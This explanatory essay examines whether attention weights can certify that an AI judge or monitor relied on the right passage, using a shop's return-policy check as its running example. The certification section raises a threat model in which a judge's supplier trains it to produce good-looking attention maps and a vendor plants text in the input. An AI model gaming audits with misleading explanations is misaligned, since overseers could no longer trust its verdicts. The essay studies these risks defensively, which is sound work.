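# Can attention-based evidence certify that an AI evaluator considered the right content?

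## What it would mean to certify that an evaluator considered the right content

An AI evaluator is an AI model that judges something, such as an answer to a question, a summary, a piece of code, or the actions of another AI system. Companies and researchers use evaluators for checks that a person would once have done, and some people who rely on the verdicts want proof that they were based on the right part of the material. One proposed form of proof uses attention, a mechanism in most current language models that controls how much information each piece of text passes to the pieces after it. Software can record those amounts and draw them as a map over the input, but researchers have argued since at least 2019 over what such a map can prove.

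In an invented example, a shop's AI assistant drafts a reply telling a customer that the shop takes back opened headphones for 30 days after delivery. Before the reply is sent, a second model checks it. This model receives about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text, made up of its instructions, the draft reply and the shop's terms of sale, and must answer "supported" or "unsupported". The correct answer depends on a single passage of about 40 tokens in the terms, which limits returns of opened headphones to 14 days after delivery. The model correctly answers "unsupported". An auditor then asks whether the model considered that passage. The passage is the target content, meaning the part of the input on which the verdict should rest, and the auditor identifies it before looking at any attention map.

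Real prompts look much like this. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) includes one that gives a question, some reference evidence and a candidate answer, and requires a one-word reply: True if the answer is hallucinated or unsupported, False if the evidence fully supports it.

### Judges, monitors and the machinery inside them

The model in the shop is a judge, an evaluator that scores, ranks or grades answers. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which the judge takes the item under evaluation and some context, such as a grading rubric or a reference answer, and returns a score, a preference or a critique. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, to filter machine-written training data, and as the reward signal when they train other models. A monitor is an evaluator that watches another system's outputs or actions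 for problems. It might read a coding agent's log and flag a step that deletes files the task gave the agent no reason to touch.

An evaluator's verdict often decides what happens to an answer without further review. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) studies a common set-up in which the operator sends low-scoring answers to a person, or has a model redo them, and releases the rest, so a wrong answer with a high score goes straight to the user.

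Inside the judge, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. Some of these revisions treat each token separately. Others use attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the tokens before it, then brings in information from each in proportion to its share, called its attention weight. After the last layer, the final token's list determines the next word, which in the shop's case is the verdict.

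The two judge models in *Beyond Scores* (2026), Themis and Prometheus-7B-v2.0, each have 32 layers with 32 heads per layer, or 1,024 heads. On a 3,000-token file, the final position alone would have about three million attention weights. Any single picture of "the attention" is therefore a summary made by a method somebody chose.

An attribution score is any number assigned to part of the input to express its influence on the output, whatever the method. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts the methods into families. Some delete or mask a token and measure how the output changes. Some use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the token's numbers. Others fit a simple model that imitates the large one near a given input, or average a token's contribution over many combinations of tokens. Others read off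 the attention weights. This practice is old and widespread, but Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text*, point out that by the time a head assigns its weights, each token's numbers already contain information from other tokens, so the weight applies to the word in its context rather than to the word alone.

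Giving each token one number also leaves out how tokens relate to each other. In the shop's file, "14" matters only because the draft reply has "30". Sun makes the same observation about a fact-checking example, where the evidence supports a claim because the same name appears in both. A list of important tokens can include both occurrences of the name without showing the connection between them.

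### Four things "considered" can mean

The auditor's question sounds simple, but people use "considered" for at least four different claims.

1. Presence: the 14-day passage was in the text that the judge received.
2. Transmission: information from the passage reached the place where the model computes the verdict, so that the numbers there would have differed had the passage given another period.
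3. Dependence: the verdict itself would have differed had the passage given another period, say 30 days.
4. Correct weighing: the passage had the bearing on the verdict that it deserves. The judge answered "unsupported" because 14 days falls short of 30.

In the shop's case each claim requires the one above it, and none guarantees the one below. (The case has only one decisive passage for a reason. If the terms stated the rule twice, a judge could handle both statements properly and still give the same verdict after someone changed either one.)

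Presence is the easiest to establish, since the operator can keep an exact copy of the input, but content is still missing often enough to matter. You et al. note that the log of an agent's work may leave out the state of the files, databases or web pages that the agent changed, so a judge given only the log cannot see that state. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured the effect of missing content by varying only what a judge saw. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. On a larger benchmark, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565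 to 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The judges differed in price by a factor of 10 to 17, but showing them the source, the cheapest kind of fix, improved accuracy more than using a more expensive model.

In the second pair of numbers, the judges had the source and still erred on at least a fifth of the cases by this measure, so some errors have a cause other than a missing source.

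A judge can also answer from what it learned in training, which researchers call parametric knowledge. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that users cannot tell whether an output drew on this knowledge or on the supplied text. The shop's judge may have learned from thousands of other shops' policies that few sellers take back opened headphones for a month. It could answer "unsupported" on that basis without using the 14-day passage in the file. The verdict would be right by luck, and it would stay "unsupported" even after the shop changed its rule to 30 days.

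Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created this conflict deliberately. They gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to mark the candidate against the reference. Then they replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that follows the reference should accept a candidate that matches the replacement and reject one that matches the original. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the weakness varies between judges. The losses nearly disappeared when the replacement agreed with what the judge already believed, which suggests that the errors came from the judge's memory rather than from difficulty following instructions.

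A judge that ignored the reference completely would get both kinds of swapped item wrong and score near zero, while one that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 49.8%, and Lee and colleagues report the worst losses on candidates that matched the swapped reference, so it was probably doing something closer to rejecting everything. The reference affected its verdicts but did not determine them.

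Transmission without dependence is harder to picture because it happens inside the model. Suppose the auditor changes "14 days" to "30 days" in the shop's file and the judge's probability of "unsupported" drops from 0.99 to 0.93. The passage has affected the judge at the point of decision, but the verdict is still "unsupported", which is now wrong. Or suppose the auditor trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, and it recovers "14 days" perfectly from the final position. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a probe can do this even when the model doesn't use the information at all.

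*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) reports a test that comes close to showing this in practice. LLM judges checked whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. In every run, the judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, which were the decisive texts. In some runs it also saw one line from an official-looking record, and for 24 of the replaced standards that line wrongly listed the old document as in force. From the texts alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 faults. With the line added, it caught 1. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0.

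The verdicts would look the same whether the judges failed to compare the texts or compared them and deferred to the record, and Shah and colleagues do not claim to know why the judges gave them. In an exploratory run, they let a judge report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini reported a conflict on 14 of the 24 faults. It seems to have detected the conflict in many cases, at least under that prompt, and the usual reply format hid this. The other judges rarely or never reported a conflict.

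A verdict can depend on the right passage even if the judge weighs that passage incorrectly. The shop's judge might answer "unsupported" whenever the terms give a period shorter than three weeks, without comparing that period with the draft reply. If the terms said 30 days instead of 14, the verdict would change to "supported", so it depends on the passage. But the same judge would reject a reply that correctly promised 14 days. Shah and colleagues found signs of a shortcut in real judges. They tested pairs in which the newer standard had only amended the older one, leaving it in force, and every pair that a judge wrongly flagged had near-identical titles. The judges seem to have taken similar titles as a sign that the newer standard had replaced the older one. Judges can also go wrong by taking a side. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that they use verdicts such as "conflicting" too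 rarely, even where their instructions allow them.

An attention weight from the final position to the passage bears most directly on whether information was transmitted from the passage to that position. Audit buyers usually want to know whether the evaluator weighed the passage correctly. Correct weighing is two steps beyond transmission, and much of the trouble with attention-based evidence comes from inferring it directly from transmission.

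### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the auditor receives two maps of the same verdict. One gives the highest scores to the 14-day passage, and the other gives them to the section heading "Returns" and a comma. If the judge actually relied on the heading, the second map is the more accurate account, even though nearly everyone would prefer the first.

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations got its standard form in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because the odd highlighting would warn them off the wrong answers,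 but every map would misrepresent how the model works. So an explanation can convince people or help them without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

A map that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous for an audit. The auditor picked the target content because a sensible reader would rely on it, so a map that highlights it will always look right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) mentions the opposite case, in which an explanation can be perfectly faithful even though the answer is wrong. An auditor should welcome such an explanation because it exposes the bad verdict.

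A map can look right without being faithful, so faithfulness needs a test. Madsen and colleagues define it by two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the map's scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model or its input. Language models compute a numerical score for each possible next word. Suppose the map implies that removing the 14-day passage will lower the score of "unsupported" by 4.0, and the auditor allows an error of 0.5. If the auditor removes the passage and the score falls by 3.7, the map agrees with the model on that intervention. If the score falls by only 0.4, the map was wrong.

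Validity concerns the intervention. When an auditor removes a passage, either a stand-in must take its place or the surrounding text must close the gap. Madsen and colleagues object that the usual stand-ins (zeros, random tokens, arbitrary masks) produce inputs unlike any in the model's training, so the measured change combines the effect of losing the passage with the model's reaction to a strange input. Their definition admits only interventions that the model's training prepared it to handle. Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets this condition for blanks because its developers trained it to fill in masked text.

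Most judges were not trained on altered inputs. An auditor could replace the passage with fluent text of the same length, such as a rule about delivery charges, which is surely closer to the judge's training data than a row of zeros. But a strict reading of the definition requires training on the altered inputs themselves, or explicit preparation for them, so resemblance is not enough. Few evaluators in use today would qualify, but the condition is still useful as a warning about which measurements to distrust.

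By this definition, faithfulness is always relative to a set of interventions. A map might predict the effect of deleting the passage but not the effect of changing 14 to 30, which is what the auditor of the shop's judge mostly cares about. It also follows that an attention weight alone doesn't predict any particular effect. A weight of 0.2 on the passage doesn't specify how far any score will fall. Someone has to supply a rule that turns weights into predicted effects before anyone can check whether those predictions match the actual effects.

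Jacovi and Goldberg would reject a yes-or-no standard. An explanation simplifies, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs, and critics can always find such an input. They ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, stated for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. This suits an auditor, who can attach an error rate to a degree.

### What a certificate needs beyond evidence

An attention map that looks faithful and ranks the right passage highest is evidence that the evaluator considered that passage. It becomes a certificate only if it supports a stated claim with a stated error rate, under stated assumptions about who might cheat. Honest interpretability work can lack the claim, the error rate and the assumptions.

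The auditor has to fix the claim, including which attention head will count as evidence, before looking at the attention maps. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. Their analysis, which was standard at the time, made a great many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks, in which attribution methods, probes and even causal methods have produced sensible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The shop's auditor could make the same mistake, because a judge with 1,024 heads produces 1,024 maps. If each head had only a 5% chance of ranking the 14-day passage highest for reasons unrelated to the verdict, about 51 would be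 expected to do so, and an auditor who chose the head after seeing the maps could almost always find one that seemed to support the claim.

Before the audit, the auditor has to choose the target content, the heads, how to combine them and the passing score. The auditor also has to decide whether to certify presence, transmission, dependence or correct weighing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists as a distinct failure a mismatch between the quantity measured and the one the claim is about. Measuring attention and then reporting that the judge "considered" the passage may well be an example.

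Certification also requires an error rate. A false pass occurs when the audit finds that a verdict used the target content but it did not. A false alarm occurs when the audit finds that a verdict did not use the content but it did. The false-pass rate is the proportion of verdicts that pass the audit among those that did not use the content. To measure it, the auditor needs a set of verdicts for which they know, from a method other than the audit, whether the content was used. An attention map alone cannot provide this rate. The measured rate holds for the conditions under which those verdicts were produced.

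Gulati and Wunder set a useful example by limiting what they claim for their method. They trained a probe on the activity of attention heads as a judge assessed answers to mathematics problems. When only 5% of answers could be reviewed, choosing them with the probe caught more of the errors than choosing them by the judge's own confidence in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. A probe trained on one set of problems ranked answers to the other set less well than a probe trained on that other set, for every model and in both directions. The models' numerical precision and the permitted length of answers also changed between the sets, so the change of problems may not fully explain the drop. Gulati and Wunder call their method a "deployment audit tool, not a correctness guarantee" and tell users to validate it again after any change to the model, the data or the procedure.

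They also state that they did not consider an adversary. The last requirement is therefore a threat model, which states who might try to fool the test and what they can do. In the shop, perhaps nobody has a reason to cheat, but the vendor of the assistant may be able to slip text into the draft reply. The supplier of the judge, if it uses the judge's maps as a selling point, could train the model to produce maps that look good. A false-pass rate measured on models that were not trained to fool the test gives no assurance against either attack.

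Even an honest test with known error rates can mislead, because the meaning of a pass depends on how common sound verdicts were to begin with. Suppose a test passes 95% of the verdicts that used the target content and 30% of those that did not. Out of 1,000 verdicts:

| Verdicts that used the passage | Of these, pass | Of the rest, pass | Chance that a pass is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 30 | 97% |
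| 500 | 475 | 150 | 76% |
| 100 | 95 | 270 | 26% |

The test is the same in every row. A pass multiplies the odds that the passage was used by a little over three, so the final probability depends on the odds before the test. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it affects any kind of screening. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector of AI-written essays with a false-positive rate of 5%. A positive result is right about 16% of the time when one essay in a hundred comes from an AI, and 95% of the time when half of them do.

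Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call the last column of such a table the Predictive Value of Pass, and show that it can also fall when a document gets longer but the number of claims checked stays the same. In their example, a document is equally likely to be sound or to contain 2 false claims, and a reviewer checks 5 claims. As the document grows from 10 claims to 80, the share of bad documents that pass rises from 22% to 88%, and the chance that a passing document is sound drops from 82% to 53%. The same arithmetic would apply to an auditor who inspects 5 of a judge's 80 verdicts and signs off on all of them.

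A better test would make a pass more reliable. For a pass to be right 99% of the time when half the verdicts are sound, the test could let through only about 1% of the unsound ones. When 90% are sound, it could let through nearly 9%. But the auditor seldom knows what share of the verdicts is sound, and people tend to order an audit when they already have doubts. In the experiment with the faulty record, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 1 sound verdict in 24 with the misleading line in view, if only its catches count as verdicts that rested on the texts. If the 95%-and-30% test were applied to verdicts like those, a pass would be right about 12% of the time.

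## Recording attention and reading the weights

The shop's auditor has fixed the claim and the target content and now wants the judge's attention weights from the moment it chose "unsupported". How much the auditor can learn from these weights depends on where they enter the computation and what the model does with them afterwards.

### From a score to an updated token

A model represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1-8B, for example), and each layer updates the list by adding to those numbers. An attention head multiplies the list separately by three matrices learned in training to produce three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, and values hold the information that the head passes on.

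To update position *i*, the head goes through four steps.

1. It multiplies the query at *i* by the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the lists' length. The result is the score $s_{ij}$.
2. It turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax: $\alpha_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_n e^{s_{in}}$. Every weight is positive, and together they add up to 1.
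3. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.
4. It multiplies this sum by a fourth matrix, the output projection, which brings it back to full length.

The layer then adds the results from all its heads to the running representation at *i*. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the whole addition as a double sum over heads and tokens:

$$o_i = \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\, \tilde{v}^{(h)}_j$$

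Here $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value at position *j* after the output projection. A feed-forward block then updates each position separately before the next layer starts.

A weight of 0.05 means that, in this run, one head in one layer took 5% of its mix at position *i* from the value at position *j*. It doesn't show what that value contained, how large its numbers were, or whether any later layer used the result.

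The weight is also a share, so it depends on the other tokens. Suppose one token's score is 3 points higher than every other token's. Among 100 other tokens it gets a weight of 0.17, and among 2,999 others it gets 0.007, even though it matches the query equally well in both cases. Long files would therefore fail a minimum weight that an auditor had set using short ones.

### Access to the weights

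Companies that sell access to a model over the internet seldom return its attention weights. *FlashAttention with Statistics* instead uses a proxy, a small open model that reads the same context and answer and whose attention anyone can record. This is a good way to find unsupported answers. A classifier trained on the internal signals of a 4-billion-parameter proxy beat the best of nine LLM judges on two of three benchmarks. But the proxy's weights show only where the proxy attended, so they are no evidence of which passage a judge accessed through one of these companies used.

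Auditors who run the model on their own machine still can't read the attention weights afterward, because the standard fast code, FlashAttention, processes the scores in small tiles and never stores the full matrix of weights. Storing all the weights for an 8,400-token input to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers of 32 heads, would take 152 GiB of memory, more than the test machine's graphics processor could hold.

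The software released with *FlashAttention with Statistics* computes summaries of the weights without storing the matrix. While FlashAttention runs, it keeps running values for the largest weight in a row, the entropy (how widely the row spreads its weights), and the share that goes to the prompt. It looks up the weights on a few fixed positions afterwards. It has to compute the scores a second time to get the total attention that each token receives from the whole answer.

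Collecting the statistics used by five published detectors, for every head and layer of Qwen3-8B, added 16% to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. The statistics took up 22.5 KiB per answer token. They were also more accurate than those computed the usual way, because the usual method rounds each weight before adding them up. The software doesn't yet handle layers with sliding-window attention, and it needs the finished answer, so an auditor would have to replay the text through the model.

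The most useful statistic for an audit is the share of attention on a chosen span. The software computes this share for the prompt, and the same running total would work for the 40-token passage in the shop's terms. The largest weight is less useful because the software reports it without identifying the token that received it.

If the judge gives a one-word verdict, the auditor needs to store only one row of attention weights per head. For a judge with 1,024 heads and a 3,000-token file, that is about 6 megabytes at two bytes per weight, compared with 18 gigabytes for the full matrices.

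### Turning millions of weights into one score

A language model predicts each word at the position just before it, so the attention weights that fed into the verdict "unsupported" are in the row for the last prompt token. An auditor could easily read the row for "unsupported" itself by mistake, but the model computes that row only after producing the word. The software above collects its statistics from the answer's own rows, which suits long answers, but for a one-word verdict the auditor would have to count the last prompt token as part of the answer.

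Many judges write out their reasons before the verdict. Such a judge might attend to the 14-day passage while writing "the terms allow only 14 days", and then attend to that sentence when it picks the verdict. The verdict's row would then have little weight on the passage, so the auditor would also have to include the rows for the written reasons. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, account for this indirect attention by taking the attention that goes to earlier output and spreading it evenly over the input. This corrects the total attention on the input, but a comma in the delivery section receives as much of the added attention as a token in the 14-day passage.

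Heads need combining as well. If one of a layer's 32 heads gives the passage 0.60 and the others give it 0.01 each, the mean is 0.028 and the maximum is 0.60. The mean can hide a specialised head, and there is reason to think that such heads matter. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, switched off heads one at a time while five models copied a domain name or IP address out of their prompt. After further checks they kept between one and nine heads per model, out of 128 to 1,152. The trouble with the maximum is that it will also promote any token that a single irrelevant head happens to favour. (An auditor can also learn a weighting of heads from experiments that remove text.)

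An auditor also has to choose how many layers to combine, and no number is right for every model. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tested a method that combines attributions from 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers, and found that the best number varied with the dataset and was not always the largest. Choosing the best number for each dataset is fine for a benchmark, but an auditor who did so on the verdict under audit would be picking the attribution map that gives the desired answer.

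#### Attention rollout

An attention map of one layer misses information that moves between tokens over several layers. In the shop's file, the last word of the terms might collect information from the 14-day passage in one layer, and the verdict position might collect it from that word in the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the reason for attention rollout, a method that Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020. *DEX-AR* (2026) describes the steps: average each layer's attention weights over heads, add the identity matrix to account for the representation each token carries forward, rescale every row to sum to 1, and multiply the matrices of all the layers. The rescaling gives attention and the token's carried-forward representation equal weight in each row.

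Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, the last word of the terms attends to the passage with weight 0.6. In the second, the verdict position attends to that word with weight 0.5. The verdict position gives the passage no weight in either layer, so a raw map from that position shows zero for the passage. Rollout halves both weights and multiplies them, 0.30 × 0.25, for a score of 0.075.

Rollout is an improvement in principle, but it adds up every possible route through the dozens of layers in a real model. It also assumes that attention and the token's representation from the previous layer count equally everywhere, and it ignores the value vectors. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) computed rollout maps for six language models and found that they concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and varied little from sentence to sentence. An auditor can't learn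 much about a particular verdict from a map that hardly changes with the text.

Lan and colleagues compared rollout with their own method, which takes the maximum over heads in each layer and then multiplies each token's scores across layers. On 350 questions whose answers appear in a supplied text, they measured how well each method ranked the answer's tokens, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random scores got 0.113, rollout 0.147 and their method 0.601. A method does well on this test if it highlights the text a sensible reader would look at, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Still, both methods start from the same attention weights in the same model, Llama 3.1-8B, so the fourfold difference comes from how they combine those weights.

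*The Map of Misbelief* (2025), which uses attention to detect hallucinations, tries three sets of tokens with three ways of combining heads, giving nine possible scores for the same run.

### Why weight and information come apart

Even if the auditor makes all these choices in advance, the brightest spot on the map will probably be the first token of the prompt, which is often just a marker that opens the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaMA and similar models the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that softmax weights have to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to a head, so the head learns to put the spare weight where it does no harm. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam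 and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in which a model with 15 billion parameters put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, and 83% in one layer.

A sink can have a large weight and little effect because its value is small. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed correcting for this by multiplying each weight by the norm of the token's transformed value (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Suppose one head gives the opening marker a weight of 0.70 and the token "14" a weight of 0.05, and their transformed values have norms of 0.1 and 4. The marker contributes 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07 and "14" contributes 0.05 × 4 = 0.20. Although the marker's weight is 14 times as large, "14" contributes almost three times as much. Sinks are the extreme case of a more general pattern. According to *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features*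 (2025), the 2020 paper also found that frequent words tend to get high weights and have small norms.

Size is still only part of it, because contributions have directions and can cancel. Cunningham and Cirone multiply the weight by the value's norm relative to the layer's output, and then by the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

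A positive result means the token pushed the output in the direction it finally took, and a negative result means the token pushed against that direction. In Llama 3.1-8B, the attention weight alone accounted for 5.5% of the variation in this quantity across all tokens. Excluding the first token raised the figure to 44.9%, and combining weight with direction raised it further to 83.4%. So outside the sink, the raw weight is a rough guide to a token's contribution, and direction explains most of the remaining variation.

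In removal tests on four models, Cunningham and Cirone found that deleting the tokens with the largest contributions damaged the model's predictions more than deleting those with the largest weights. This is good evidence for preferring the corrected score, but that score only measures tokens against the output of one layer, and the model produces its verdict later. A token whose value vector is nearly perpendicular to that output gets a contribution near zero, even though a later layer may use the perpendicular part.

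*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) describes blanking out the first token before averaging as a common practice. In the example above, removing the marker and rescaling the rest would raise the weight of "14" from 0.05 to 0.17 with no change in the model. The auditor should say whether this was done to the map. Blanking out the first token also misses sinks elsewhere. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found some in the middle of long reasoning texts, for instance at tokens 1,120 and 2,768 of a text from DeepSeek-14B. These tokens were ordinary up to layer 22 and then became sinks. Secondary sinks usually carry little meaning, and not every model has them. But if a comma inside the target content became one, it would look like close attention to the passage.

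Sinks do affect the model's output. When Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector, the model's predictions got steadily worse. This vector points away from those of ordinary tokens, with an average cosine of about -0.2, and seems to cancel the combined small contributions of many barely relevant tokens.

#### What a position holds by the time a head reads it

The corrections so far assume that the value at a token's position is about that token. But earlier layers have already mixed in information from other tokens, and an experiment with number sequences shows how far this can go. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the model on lists in which the numbers never repeat but the steps between them do. One list contains 411, 417, 409 and, much later, 444, 450. Both 411 and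 444 come after a step of 7 and are followed by a step of 6. The step after 417 is -8, so the number after 450 should be 442.

A simple probe could recover the step of -8 from the position of "409" after the seventh layer. Chowdhury and colleagues then copied the internal state at that kind of position into a run on a list of only 100s. They also copied the final position's queries so that it would attend to the right place. The model became more likely to answer with 100 plus the stored step, which would be 92 here. So when the final position attends to "409", it collects the difference between 409 and 417. An attention map would highlight "409" but not "417", even though the answer depends equally on both.

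The shop's judge makes a similar comparison. A position in the draft reply might hold something like "longer than the terms allow", and the verdict position might then attend only to the draft. The map would show little attention on the passage, even though the judge had compared 30 with 14 correctly.

The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a toy model that has to output the bit stored in one memory cell. Flipping that bit flipped the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other cell changed it about 0.5% of the time. Yet for most cells, the final position's attention barely concentrated on the right one. This shows that a model can use a piece of input almost perfectly with almost no sign of it in the attention weights, though a tiny model on an artificial task is little evidence of how often this happens in real judges.

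#### Models with fewer weights to read

Some newer designs use gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a number that the model computes from the input. This lets a head contribute nothing without needing a sink. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, as Rizwan and colleagues report it, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The maps should be easier to read, but the auditor now has to record the gate as well, because a head that puts a weight of 0.6 on the passage contributes almost nothing if its gate is close to zero.

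Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has no softmax attention in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers carry a fixed-size summary from token to token and update it at each one, so they produce no softmax weights to record. The other 24 layers do produce them, but an attention map of a judge built this way would leave out about three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens.

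An auditor also cannot rely on a published claim that a design removes the attention sink. Rizwan and colleagues trained four small models of about a million parameters each, and gating did not reproduce its published effect. Changing the training objective removed almost all of the sink without any change to the architecture. Models that small may well behave differently from a commercial judge, which is another reason to measure the sink in the judge itself.

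### What masking can prove

Attention can completely rule out the direct influence of an input that is masked. Software can mask a connection between two positions by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero. Ordinary language models use a mask to stop every position from attending to later ones, so each position's output depends only on the tokens up to that point, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) states the general result for one layer, that the output at a position is not a function of the inputs masked from it.

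With many layers, information can still arrive by relay, so the auditor has to follow every route. Yang (2026), in *Post-Boundary Bridge*, gives the rule. Let $A_\ell(t)$ be the positions that position *t* may attend to in layer $\ell$, in any head, and let $R_\ell(t)$ be the tokens that can have influenced *t* after that layer:

$$R_0(t) = \{t\}, \qquad R_{\ell+1}(t) = R_\ell(t) \cup \bigcup_{s \in A_{\ell+1}(t)} R_\ell(s)$$

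The proof goes layer by layer. At the start, each position holds only its own token. If each position depends only on its own set after a given layer, then in the next layer it can add only the sets of the positions it attends to, because the feed-forward block processes each position separately. So if the passage is outside the verdict position's set after the last layer, changing the passage's words cannot change the verdict. This holds for any input and any learned weights.

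Yang also tested the rule on a model whose attention never crossed the borders between fixed blocks of text. The model had to pick one of four labels when the clue lay in another block. On 1,280 groups of such questions, it scored exactly 25%, which is chance.

Information relayed through several layers can travel further than the span one layer attends to. If each position attends to itself and the 127 tokens before it, a stack of 20 such layers can carry information across 20 × 127 = 2,540 tokens. In the shop's 3,000-token file, information from a passage 2,500 tokens before the verdict could reach it, but information from 2,600 tokens before could not. Adding one layer of full attention would let information from any earlier passage reach the verdict.

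An auditor can easily mask too little. *CASE* (2026) stops a model's answer from attending directly to its instructions, so that the answer has to go through the written reasoning. The answer can still depend on the instructions, because the reasoning had access to them. Similarly, if the auditor masks the passage only from the shop's verdict position, the rest of the terms and the draft reply can still carry information from it to the verdict. The mask has to hide the passage from every later position, in all heads and layers. Kadir and colleagues switch off a head at every position in the text for a similar reason.

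The guarantee also covers only the run with the mask in place. In an ordinary judge, every position can attend to everything before it, and softmax never gives an unmasked token a weight of exactly zero. The passage is therefore always available on a normal run, and the guarantee doesn't show whether the verdict depended on it. The guarantee is useful for designing evaluators. For example, a company that wants to prove that its judge ignored an applicant's name could mask the name throughout, but it would have to make sure that the name didn't appear somewhere else in the file.

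An open path allows the passage to affect the verdict, but it doesn't prove that the passage was used. Yang notes that learned parameters "need not use every allowed path". The value at the passage may be close to zero, or one head may add 0.20 in some direction while another subtracts 0.20. Even if the information arrives, later layers may not use it, or it may shift the score of "unsupported" too little to change the verdict. In Yang's results, a small model with full attention in all 20 layers had an open path to every clue, yet it picked the right one of four candidates only about 70% of the time. Another model, with local attention in 15 of the 20 layers and about a quarter as many attention scores to compute, got 81%.

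An auditor can sometimes tell from the wiring alone that a model did not use a passage, but whether it did use one depends on the learned parameters and the file in question. If nobody has trained the model to produce misleading attention weights, recording them with their values and directions gives the auditor a reasonable idea of what reached the verdict position in each layer. To find out whether the verdict depended on the 14-day passage, the auditor has to change something and see whether the verdict changes.

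## The dispute over whether attention explains a prediction

Before 2019, researchers often printed an attention map beside a prediction and let readers take the highlighted words as the reason for it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether this interpretation was justified. The question became a dispute that same year, when one paper raised similar doubts and another replied to Jain and Wallace.

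All three papers used models much simpler than the shop's judge. The typical one was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It reads in both directions, so each word's hidden state, a list of numbers, can reflect the whole text. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a classifier turns that average into a prediction such as "positive review". The attention weights are applied one step before the output, and no later layer can discard the information they bring in. In that respect, attention had a better chance of explaining predictions in these models than it would in a modern judge.

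### Comparing weights with influence

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, heavily weighted words should also be influential by other measures. They trained models on 12 English tasks, including sentiment, news topics, hospital notes and question answering. They ranked each text's words by attention weight and compared that ranking with one based on gradients and another based on leave-one-out tests, which remove one word at a time.

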